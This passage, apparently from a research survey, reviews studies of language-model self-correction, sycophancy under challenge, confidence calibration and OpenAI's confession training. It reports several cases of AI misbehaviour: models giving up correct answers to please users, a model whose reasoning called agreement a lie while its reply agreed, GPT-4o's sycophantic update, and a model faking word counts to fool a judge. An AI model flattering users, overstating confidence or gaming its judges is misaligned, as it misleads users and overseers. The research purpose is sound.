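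| | Liu, Wang and colleagues, July | Liu, Song and colleagues, October |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
| Training problems | Competition-style mathematics | GSM8K, school mathematics |
| Feedback after a wrong answer | "Try again" | The answer is wrong or badly formatted, so reflect and try again |
| Reward for succeeding later | Halves with each turn, with a penalty for repetition | Full reward in two versions, a gradually falling one in a third |
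| Main comparison | Five turns with feedback for one model, five independent attempts for the other | Eight turns and eight independent attempts for both models |

The difference in difficulty probably explains much of the disagreement. School mathematics leaves little room for improvement, since the single-turn model in the July experiments already solved 93.0% of GSM8K. Multi-turn training added 2.3 points on GSM8K, compared with 8.8 on the harder problems. The two teams' results are therefore not far apart on the task they both used.

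The rewards also differed. In two of the October versions, a right answer on the eighth turn earned as much as one on the first, so the reward did little to encourage getting it right immediately. When the reward fell with each turn, the gap between the single-turn and multi-turn models on independent attempts became much smaller. Liu, Wang and colleagues, whose reward fell faster, found that multi-turn training improved even the first attempt.

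Liu, Song and colleagues object that the July comparison was unfair because a model told to "try again" receives a signal that its last answer was wrong, while a model making independent attempts does not. This objection applies to the headline result, a success rate up to 14% higher. But the July paper also compares models trained with one, five and ten turns when all of them receive feedback over five turns. Multi-turn training still performed better, by more than 6% in relative terms.

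The October results also have a measurement problem, because Liu, Song and colleagues tested their models at temperature 0, where a model always chooses its most probable next token. Eight independent attempts should then be almost identical and count as little more than one. The single-turn model scored about the same on these attempts as it did over eight turns with feedback, so being told it was wrong seems to have helped very little. This agrees with the July finding that single-turn models repeat themselves. The multi-turn models started lower and caught up once they received feedback, which suggests they learned to use it.

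In both experiments, the feedback reveals that there is a mistake, so neither shows that a model can find one without help. The feedback also appears only after wrong answers, so a model can learn to treat it as proof of a mistake, which may make it more likely to give in to a user who is wrong. SCoRe avoids this by giving the same instruction after right answers as well. *MulFeRL* (2026) uses more detailed written feedback, but also only after failed attempts.

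### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, often with words such as "Wait". In Tsui's test, these models had little or no blind spot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which learned by imitating a reasoning model, reached the right answer on 91.6% of the school problems when the inserted error appeared in its own response and 88.9% when it appeared in the user's message.

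When reasoning models reflect on an answer they have already reached, they rarely correct a mistake of their own. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models. They located every point where a model reached a possible answer and checked whether the reflection that followed changed it. Over 90% of the time, the model arrived at the same answer again or another correct one. In most cases, fewer than 2% of reflections replaced a wrong answer with a right one. Reflection after the first answer used between 16.8% and 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

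The 2% figure understates how often the models correct their mistakes, because it includes answers that were already right. But even after a wrong answer, models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned on reasoning examples had only a 4% to 6% chance of giving a right one next. Raising the share of training examples that contained a successful correction from none to all did not clearly change that rate. This is further evidence that imitating corrections does not teach a model to make its own.

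Reinforcement learning with checked answers did little to improve self-correction. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after such training. The accuracy of their first answers rose by 7.7 and 4.6 points, while the contribution of later reflection rose by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. SCoRe produced a larger gain on second attempts, but it explicitly rewarded improvement.

This analysis does not count mistakes that a model corrects before its first answer, so it may miss much of the useful checking. Models seem to do little useful checking after that answer. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers by checking them, and all five corrections were to the formatting. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), small models gained an average of 4.4% from hints they wrote for themselves, and reasoning models gained no more than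 others.

Models can recover from a mistake without admitting it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserted errors into models' reasoning and let them continue. The models explicitly corrected the error in 27% of cases. In some others, they reached the right answer without mentioning the error, as an assistant does if it answers "$80.50 each" and says nothing about the wrong total.

Noticing a mistake may be harder than correcting it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), a November study of four families of open models, concludes that they fail to correct themselves mainly because they do not monitor their reasoning as they write it. Inserting an expression of uncertainty steered them away from wrong answers, much as "Wait" did in Tsui's test. But the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems even when the researchers showed them where the error was. The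 study therefore proposes a separate monitor that looks for errors and prompts the model to reconsider.

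## Whether models hold or change an answer when challenged

A user who asks "Are you sure?" gives an assistant a reason to check its answer without saying whether the answer is wrong. An assistant that then drops a right answer is sycophantic, meaning that it gives the answer the user seems to want instead of the accurate one. An assistant that keeps a wrong answer also fails, so the challenge tests whether a model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

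### Why neither holding nor yielding is always right

Suppose a model gets 80% of two-option questions right, and a challenger always argues for the other option. If the model keeps a share h of its right answers and changes a share c of its wrong ones,

final accuracy = 0.8 × h + 0.2 × c

| Response to challenges | Right answers kept | Wrong answers changed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hold | 100% | 0% | 80% |
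| Always yield | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Hold or yield selectively | 90% | 70% | 86% |

The selective model loses 8 points by giving up right answers and gains 14 by fixing wrong ones. The same rates would lower a more accurate model's score. If 95% of its first answers were right, it would lose 9.5 points by giving up a tenth of them and could gain at most 5 by fixing the wrong ones.

The effect of yielding on accuracy also depends on which answers people challenge. If users challenged every wrong answer but only one right answer in ten, a model that always yielded would raise its overall accuracy from 80% to 92%. A test that challenges only right answers therefore favors models that hold their answers, and challenging only wrong answers has the opposite effect.

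When challenged, some models are more likely to replace a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, challenged the answers that two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters gave to trivia questions. The models replaced 41.8% and 43.1% of their right answers with wrong ones but corrected only about 13% of their wrong answers. At those rates, a model that started with 80% of its answers right would end with fewer than half right.

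### How preference data can reward giving way

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that judges reward it. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, judges were more likely to choose a reply if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic reply over a correct one, and optimizing replies for a preference model's score sometimes made them less truthful.

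More recent measurements suggest a weaker and less uniform effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how much replies in three datasets agreed with the user's claims. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's crowdworker data, and Community Alignment collects judgements from people in five countries. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

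| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Some of this agreement was appropriate because the user was right. For valid factual claims, the gap was above 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model could still learn from such data to associate agreement with reward more broadly.

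Even a modest preference for agreement can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of RLHF, in which the trained policy reweights the starting model's replies by their scores:

π_trained(y | p) ∝ π_start(y | p) × e^(β × r(p, y))

Here r is the learned score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and that replies agreeing with the claim score 1 point higher than replies correcting it. The trained model then agrees 40% of the time with β = 1 and 65% of the time with β = 2. If the correcting replies score 1 point higher instead, the trained model agrees about 8% of the time with β = 1.

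To find out which case is more common, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each prompt and scored them with public reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts, and for slightly more when the user asked "Are you sure?" Selecting the highest-scoring of several replies made models more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest. Reward models thus favoured correction more often than agreement, but optimization can still do considerable damage on a third of prompts. (The paper also conjectures that the bias is stronger when people judge replies to their own prompts.)

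The paper proposes subtracting a penalty from the score of any reply that agrees with a false claim. In the example, a penalty of 1 point would keep agreement at 20%. But the developer has to know that the claim is false, which after a challenge means knowing whether the model's first answer was right. Penalizing all agreement instead would also discourage the model from accepting valid corrections.

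### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

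OpenAI completed the release on 25 April and began a full rollback three days later. Offline evaluations before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' reactions.

Those reactions were poor evidence because OpenAI measured them partly with thumbs ratings, the same kind of feedback used to train the update. If people reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do well in both training and evaluation. Customers in the simulated shop described earlier were also satisfied until they learned what they had bought. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy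 tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a launch.

The episode is only suggestive evidence about user ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresh data, and OpenAI did not separate the effects of those changes from the effect of the ratings.

### Which stage of training teaches a model to give way

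Open models provide better evidence because some developers publish a version after each stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions and separated two behaviours that other studies often combine.

Models already deferred to a claim in the original question, such as "I think the answer is B," after pretraining, and they gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. The tendency to drop an answer after the user objects arose mainly in later training. Base models, which have had only pretraining, usually kept their right answers when the user wrote, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The released models dropped more than half of the answers they held least firmly and 6% to 52% of those they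 held most firmly.

Yao and colleagues measured firmness by how much more probable the model's answer was than the alternative. When the user named an alternative, firmness had almost no effect on whether several of the models switched. OLMo-2 switched to the user's answer on all the questions where it was firmest, while Qwen2.5 Instruct did so on only about a quarter of its own. A model that switches regardless of how firmly it held its answer isn't using the challenge to assess itself.

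The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, which uses three kinds of sycophancy test on three families of open models. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points. One test challenged models with up to four increasingly forceful rebuttals. Unlike Yao and colleagues, Yang and Zehr's team found that base models readily gave up right answers, in 59% to 78% of cases. The two teams set up base models for conversation differently and scored different kinds of answer, so it remains unclear how readily base models yield.

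Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training. They used 11 wordings to challenge answers to 1,000 questions that all their models had first answered correctly. OLMo 3 7B gave up 12% of its correct answers before DPO and 32% after.

The table compares what the three teams found when preference training followed supervised fine-tuning.

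| Model | Study | Right answers given up before preference training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Blank and colleagues | 12% | 32% |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yang and colleagues | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B | Yao and colleagues | – | Higher |
| Tülu 3 8B | Blank and colleagues | – | Slightly lower |
| Tülu 3 8B | Yang and colleagues | 50.9% | 45.1% |
| Tülu 3 8B | Yao and colleagues | – | Lower |
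| SmolLM3 3B | Yang and colleagues | 53.4% | 48.0% |

The size of the effect varies between studies, but its direction is the same wherever they tested the same model. Preference training made the OLMo models yield more and Tülu 3 yield less. The effect therefore seems to depend on the preference data, and Blank and colleagues identify one feature of the data that matters.

In about half of OLMo 3's preference pairs, the preferred reply came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from Qwen3-0.6B. Qwen3-32B gave up right answers under challenge 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. DPO moves the trained model towards whatever distinguishes the model that produced the preferred replies from the one that produced the rejected replies, and this seems to include how each responds to challenges. Swapping the labels, so that the smaller model's replies became the preferred ones, reduced the share of right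 answers the trained model gave up from 35% to 0.6%. Across 15 pairs of reply-generating models, the ratio between the two models' rates of giving way predicted the trained model's rate well (R² = 0.76).

Only 4% of the preference data was multi-turn, and only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact. None showed an assistant giving up a right answer. Single-turn comparisons can therefore change how a model responds to challenges in a later turn, even if no judge saw a challenge. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase, which suggests that the contrast between replies matters. But the test used only questions the model had first answered correctly, so a rate of 0.6% could reflect good judgement or a refusal to change any answer.

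These results also make it harder to blame supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues point out that much of the data for that stage comes from frontier models that have already had preference training. A preference for agreement could enter through those examples even if the developer collects no comparisons.

Model size alone does not explain the pattern. In tests by Blank and colleagues, larger post-trained models often yielded more than smaller ones. Yao and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters and found that larger base models were only slightly firmer than smaller ones, while post-training made models firmer at every size. However, they tested responses to claims in the original question, not to objections raised after an answer.

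### Training on right and wrong first answers

Developers can also put challenges directly into the preference data. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Ask Again, Then Fail*, did this after finding that "Are you sure?" cost ChatGPT about 44 points of accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no reasoning questions. Their method, Unwavering-FQ, ranks the possible outcomes of a challenge from best to worst:

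1. right, then right
2. wrong, then right
3. wrong, then wrong
4. right, then wrong

Giving up a right answer ranks below sticking to a wrong one. To build the pairs, ChatGPT answered a question, received a challenge, and wrote its next reply with a hidden hint that depended on whether its first answer was right.

| First answer | Hint for the preferred reply | Hint for the rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
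| Right | "Believe yourself." | A wrong answer, presented as correct |
| Wrong | The correct answer | "Believe yourself." |

The researchers removed the hints from the finished dialogues and filtered the dialogues by hand, obtaining about 2,600 pairs. Without the hints, the examples show whether to hold or yield but not how the assistant could have known which to do, so the trained model has to base that decision on something else.

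The researchers first trained Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, to imitate about 3,600 preferred dialogues, then trained it with DPO on the pairs. The table averages results from three reasoning tests and three kinds of challenge whose exact wording was new to the model.

| Training | First answers right | Right answers lost after a challenge | Wrong answers corrected after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
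| None | 35.2% | 54.9% | 15.8% |
| Imitation | 55.1% | 30.2% | 28.4% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 55.6% | 22.1% | 27.1% |

Imitation produced most of the improvement on both measures. DPO helped the model keep more right answers but slightly reduced its corrections. Xie and colleagues suspect this happened because their ranking places "right, then right" above "wrong, then right". But they put both outcomes on the preferred side of the pairs, so DPO never trained the model to prefer one to the other. The drop in corrections was 1.4 points, which could be noise.

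On the arithmetic test, DPO made the model abandon more of its right answers after all three kinds of challenge, a setback the averages don't show. Imitation had raised first-answer accuracy on the same test from about 4% to over 60%, so the model had partly learned how to do the problems. Xie and colleagues did not train a version only on challenges to right answers, so their results don't show whether the examples of correction prevented stubbornness.

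### Scoring replies by where a debate leads

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, ran that comparison. Their method, persuasion-balanced training (PBT), has two small language models debate trivia questions. One tries to persuade the other with logic, emotion or claims of credibility, while the other follows an instruction to be receptive or resistant. The models write several alternative replies at each turn, so the debate branches into a tree. A branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

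Each reply gets a point if its answer is correct, plus the scores of all the replies directly below it in the tree:

score(reply) = 1 if its answer is correct, otherwise 0, + the sum of the scores of the next replies

Suppose a model correctly says that the chairs cost $322, and its opponent insists on $312. If the model holds its answer and two of the opponent's three possible next replies then give $322 and end the debate, holding scores at least 1 + 2 = 3. If the model yields, both agree on the wrong total, so that branch of the debate ends and yielding scores 0. The researchers pair alternative replies to the same message and label the higher-scoring one as preferred. These are last-turn comparisons, but their labels depend on the rest of the debate, much like those of double-turn preferences.

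The formula could reward a model for continuing to argue against a correct answer. A model that accepts the answer immediately ends the debate and scores only 1, while one that keeps arguing could score more if the opponent repeats the answer in several branches. The results suggest that the model still learned to accept corrections.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used imitation and DPO to train models on a balanced number of examples in which they should resist a challenge and examples in which they should accept one. They also trained models only to resist or only to accept. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-70B. The first two columns show accuracy on trivia questions before and after the challenge "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The other columns come from a separate test in which half of the arguments pushed the model from a right answer towards a wrong one and half did the reverse.

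| Training | Before "Are you sure?" | After | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 40.1% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Only to accept | 65.2% | 55.7% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Only to resist | 43.9% | 43.5% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| PBT | 73.2% | 73.4% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

A model trained only to resist almost never changed its answer after "Are you sure?", but it was also much less accurate to begin with and nearly unable to accept a correction. Results varied widely between runs because the model sometimes learned to refuse to answer. The trade-off was clearer in two smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, kept 54.7% of its right answers after resist-only training, up from 27.1%, but corrected only 19.4% of its wrong ones, down from 59.2%. PBT raised both figures, to 61.7% and 60.2%.

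A test of resistance alone would not have shown this damage, because the resist-only model did better on it than the PBT model. On questions where an adversary argued for false claims, resist-only training cut the rate at which the 70B model adopted them from 60.8% to 15.1%, while PBT cut it to 22.7%.

The balanced test can also be misleading, because half of its first answers are wrong. In the earlier example with 80% of first answers right, the PBT model's rates would give a final accuracy of 78%, slightly worse than never changing an answer, and the untrained model's rates would give 56%. PBT is a large improvement, but persuasive arguments would still lead an accurate model to change more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

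Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined why the PBT version of Llama-3.1-8B changed its answers. A simple statistical model predicted these decisions with 96% accuracy, relying mainly on the probabilities Llama assigned to its own answer and to the proposed alternative. How confident either side sounded had no significant effect. A challenge should prompt this kind of self-assessment, but it cannot help when Llama assigns a higher probability to its wrong answer than to the right one.

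In debates between models, PBT also made the speaking order matter less. When an untrained 70B model answered before a weaker 8B partner, the partner often led it to a wrong answer. After PBT, the stronger model usually raised the weaker one's accuracy, whichever answered first.

### Current models under sustained pressure

How often a model changes its answer depends heavily on how it is challenged. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models changed 4% to 11% of their answers after a neutral "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% after an explicit false claim. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave up a correct judgement in 18% of trials.

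Persistence makes a larger difference. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to play a mistaken user who never gives in, adapts to each reply and makes a new argument every turn. The test has 100 questions that contain a false assumption and 100 that rest on a stereotype. A model "collapses" when it asserts the false claim or stereotype as a general truth. The table shows in how many of the 100 conversations of each kind the model had collapsed after 5 and 25 turns.

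| Model | False assumption, 5 turns | False assumption, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

For each model, the false-assumption figures include two to eight conversations in which the model never gave the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 5 was both a tested model and the judge, which could have affected its own result, though a person who checked 100 verdicts agreed with 88.

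A five-turn test would have missed many of these failures, and a scripted one would have missed even more. After five turns, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 50% of conversations with adaptive challenges, but in 20% with fixed ones. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position in 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0% for faulty logic and 21.6% for plain disagreement.

When models abandoned a correct position, it often still appeared in their reasoning. This was true of 50% to 89% of the cases that Tang and colleagues could examine, depending on the model and the type of question. In one conversation about whether traffic lights detect cars by weight, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models were pleasing the user and had not lost the correct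 answer. That explanation fits this example well, but in other cases the reasoning may have only repeated a fact from earlier in the conversation.

Reasoning before replying did not keep the open model Olmo 3 7B from collapsing when challenged. After 25 turns, the version trained to reason had collapsed on 88 of the false assumptions and 62 of the stereotypes, compared with 90 and 44 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version. The two versions are the same size but were trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the difference. The base model mostly repeated itself, so it could not be compared fairly with the post-trained versions.

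The simulated user in SPINE is always wrong, so a model that never changed a correct first answer would look ideal. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tests models that handle both images and text, similarly keeps only questions that the model first answers correctly. A model trained only to resist challenges would probably do well on both tests.

*Geometric Parrots* (2026) reports how often ten vision-language models give up right answers and how often they accept corrections to wrong ones. Grok 4.6 gave up 2.3% of its right answers to questions it could answer by reading an image directly, but 26.4% when the answer required the longest chain of inference. All ten models were also least likely to accept corrections on those hardest questions, where their acceptance rates were 9.3 to 29.8 points lower than on the next-hardest questions. This suggests that Grok 4.6 was less able to tell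 which answer was right on the hardest questions, because if it had merely become more agreeable, it should have accepted more corrections as well as more false claims.

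## What models learn to say about their confidence and failures

A user has little reason to challenge an answer that sounds certain. Whether anyone catches a mistake therefore depends partly on what the assistant says about its own reliability, both when it answers and afterwards. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and states how sure it is of each answer:

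| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 20 points |

The model is well calibrated when it states 60% and overconfident when it states 90%. Averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers, gives a calibration error of 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 20 = 12 points. But a low error doesn't by itself make stated confidence useful. This model is right 66 times in 100, so it could bring its error to zero by stating 66% every time, and the user couldn't tell from the stated confidence which answers to check.

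A model's internal probabilities, the confidence it states, and its later account of its errors can be inconsistent with one another. An assistant might assign a probability of 60% to "$312", write that it is 95% sure, and never mention afterwards that the answer was wrong. Training can change any one of these without changing the others.

### What RLHF does to a model's probabilities

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) that large pretrained models were well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. The probability a model gave an option roughly matched how often options with that probability were right. After RLHF, calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5, which flattens the probabilities, largely repaired it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed a similar loss of calibration.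 On part of MMLU, GPT-4's calibration error rose from 0.7 points before post-training to 7.4 points after it.

RLHF can have this effect even if judges don't prefer replies that sound certain, because it multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(β × r). Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 60% and the only alternative 40%, and these figures match how often such answers are right. If the reward model scores the likelier answer 1 point higher and β is 1, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 4.1 and the probability from 60% to 80%. The answer is still right only 60% of the time. A temperature of 2.5 divides the logarithm of the odds by 2.5, which brings the probability down to 64%. In this example, training made the model's probabilities more extreme but kept their order, so they still hold most of the original information.

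Those results describe models several generations old, and the correction is harder to apply to current ones. A reasoning model works out its answer before stating it, so by the time it writes "312", that token may have a probability near 100% even if the reasoning was shaky. When an agent reports on an afternoon of programming, there is no single token whose probability could measure its confidence. Users of such systems have to judge confidence from the text itself.

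### Why confident wording scores well

RLHF also affects how confident models say they are. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that models tend to overstate confidence in their own replies after RLHF, and traced this to the reward models used in PPO, which favoured replies that stated high confidence, whatever their quality. With such a reward model, "$312, confidence 9 out of 10" can score higher than "$312, confidence 4 out of 10". The policy can then raise its reward by stating a higher number, which is much easier than becoming more accurate.

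The paper proposes two remedies. PPO-M includes explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training, so that the reward reflects how well a reply's stated confidence matches its quality. PPO-C instead adjusts each reward during reinforcement learning according to how far it lies above or below a running average of past rewards. A simple rule of this kind would be

adjusted reward = r + w × (r − average) × (c − 0.5)

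where c is the stated confidence from 0 to 1 and w sets the size of the adjustment. With an average of 1 and w = 0.5, a reply with a reward of 3 gets 3.4 if it states 90% confidence and 2.7 if it states 20%. For a reply with a reward of −1, the figures are −1.4 and −0.7, so the lower confidence now pays better.

Both methods reduced calibration error while keeping performance comparable to ordinary PPO. But both infer quality from preferences, so if judges liked a reply with a hidden error, the methods would treat high confidence in that reply as justified. PPO-C also compares each reward with a running average, although scores for different prompts aren't directly comparable, so an above-average reward may reflect the prompt more than the answer.

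People also respond strongly to confident wording. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers introduced by different phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
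| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I am not confident, maybe it's" | 0% |

Most of the paper's figures are multiples of 4%, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. But the difference between certainty and doubt is clear, and it shows that even an honest hedge can lead people to ignore correct answers. If a model is right half the time when it writes "I'm not sure, maybe it's", people who ignore nearly all of these answers will ignore most of the correct ones.

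Someone can rely on an answer without preferring it in a comparison. But the paper also examined preference datasets used in post-training and found that people were biased against texts that expressed uncertainty. A policy trained on those choices would learn not to express uncertainty.

### A missing check or a missing turn

A judge who sees only one reply doesn't see what a confident error leads to, so the single turn is an obvious suspect. Yet one turn is enough to reward calibration if the judge knows the right answer. Suppose a program checks the answer and gives

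reward = 1 − (stated confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% earns an average of 0.79, while stating 100% earns 0.70. A judge who can't check the answer and likes confidence will give the higher reward to 100%.

Besides checking the answer, the reward has to give the model a reason to admit when it is unsure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) notes that some datasets reward a confident guess more than an honest admission of uncertainty. If a right answer scores 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

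An extra turn helps only if it brings new evidence, as hindsight simulation does. A follow-up question that assumes the $312 total is correct brings none. The remedies in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* reduced calibration error without adding a turn. The main cause therefore seems to be that judges can't or don't check the answer. Having only one turn makes this worse when a later message would have exposed the error. To test this directly, researchers could show the same judges the same replies with and without an answer key, and with and without the follow-up.

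### Training with a listener

The team that later developed persuasion-balanced training first used preference data to make models' confidence more accurate. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, had a "speaker" model answer questions and a simulated listener decide whether to accept each answer. The speaker could signal confidence explicitly, for instance with a percentage, or implicitly through its tone. The preference labels depend on both the listener's decision and the correct answer:

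| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
| Answer is wrong | Bad outcome | Good outcome |

LACIE distinguishes wrong answers that a listener accepts from those the listener rejects, a difference that ordinary comparisons tend to miss. If $312 is wrong, a judge choosing between "It's definitely $312" and "I'm guessing, but perhaps $312" may pick the more fluent answer. LACIE ranks the hedged one higher if the listener rejects it, because the wrong answer has then done no harm. If $312 is right, the same rule favours the confident version.

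Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal trained Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B this way on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The models became better calibrated as judged by the simulated listener, and their expressed confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. They also declined to answer more often. Truthfulness rose considerably on TruthfulQA, although the training used only trivia. When people took the listener's place, they accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the trained model and about as many right ones. Testing with people was important because the model could have learned to signal doubt in ways that only the simulated listener understood.

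A listener who can only accept or reject an answer gives the speaker little reason to express degrees of confidence. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, persuading the listener to accept it leads to a good outcome 70% of the time, and persuading them to reject it does so 30% of the time. The speaker therefore does best to sound convincing whenever its chance of being right is above 50%, whether it is 55% or 95%. Penalizing accepted errors more heavily would raise this threshold.

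LACIE also needs questions with known answers. Because the speaker never responds to the listener's decision, the method trains a model to signal doubt in advance but gives it no practice in revisiting a mistake the listener has already accepted.

### Rewarding an honest report

In work published in December 2025, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a second output, called a confession, whenever a system message asked for one. A confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

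A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, which in practice means how complete its list is, how accurate its assessment is, and how well it covers the uncertainties. This score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so the model can earn one reward for an answer that cheats and another for admitting it. If a single reward covered the whole conversation, a judge who read an admission might mark the conversation down, and training would then discourage admissions.

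In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model said it had not met the requirement.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain why a model wouldn't fool the second judge as well. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a genuine attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the reward model. Training then favours the trick. A false confession might also fool its judge half the time. But a model that has used a trick can easily point to it, and the judge can easily confirm it. If the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly earns the higher reward.

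To test this, the researchers used the same weak judge for the answers and the confessions in the word-counting task. The model learned to write answers that exploited the judge, so the judge's verdicts on those answers became less accurate during training. The model's confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all its failures to follow the instructions.

The argument works less well for a false report that nothing went wrong. To reject it, the judge has to find the fault without help, which is about as hard as checking the original answer. If the judge misses 80% of the faults that a model leaves out, leaving a fault out will succeed 80% of the time, and confessing has to succeed more often than that to be the better strategy. A model could also admit a trivial fault and leave out a serious one.

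Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then did not confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Under OpenAI's definition, this seems to be a share of all cases, not just those where the model broke an instruction. The model would have left about 9% of its failures unconfessed if it broke an instruction in half of all cases, and about 44% if it did so in only a tenth.

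Almost all the missed confessions came from what OpenAI calls genuine confusion, when the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. Confessions should therefore reveal deliberate shortcuts better than unnoticed mistakes, since an assistant that believes 14 × $23 is $312 doesn't know it has an error to report. A confession also covers only the last answer, so after answering "$78 each," the model might confirm that the division was correct without rechecking the earlier total. The user wouldn't see the confession unless the developer chose to pass it on.

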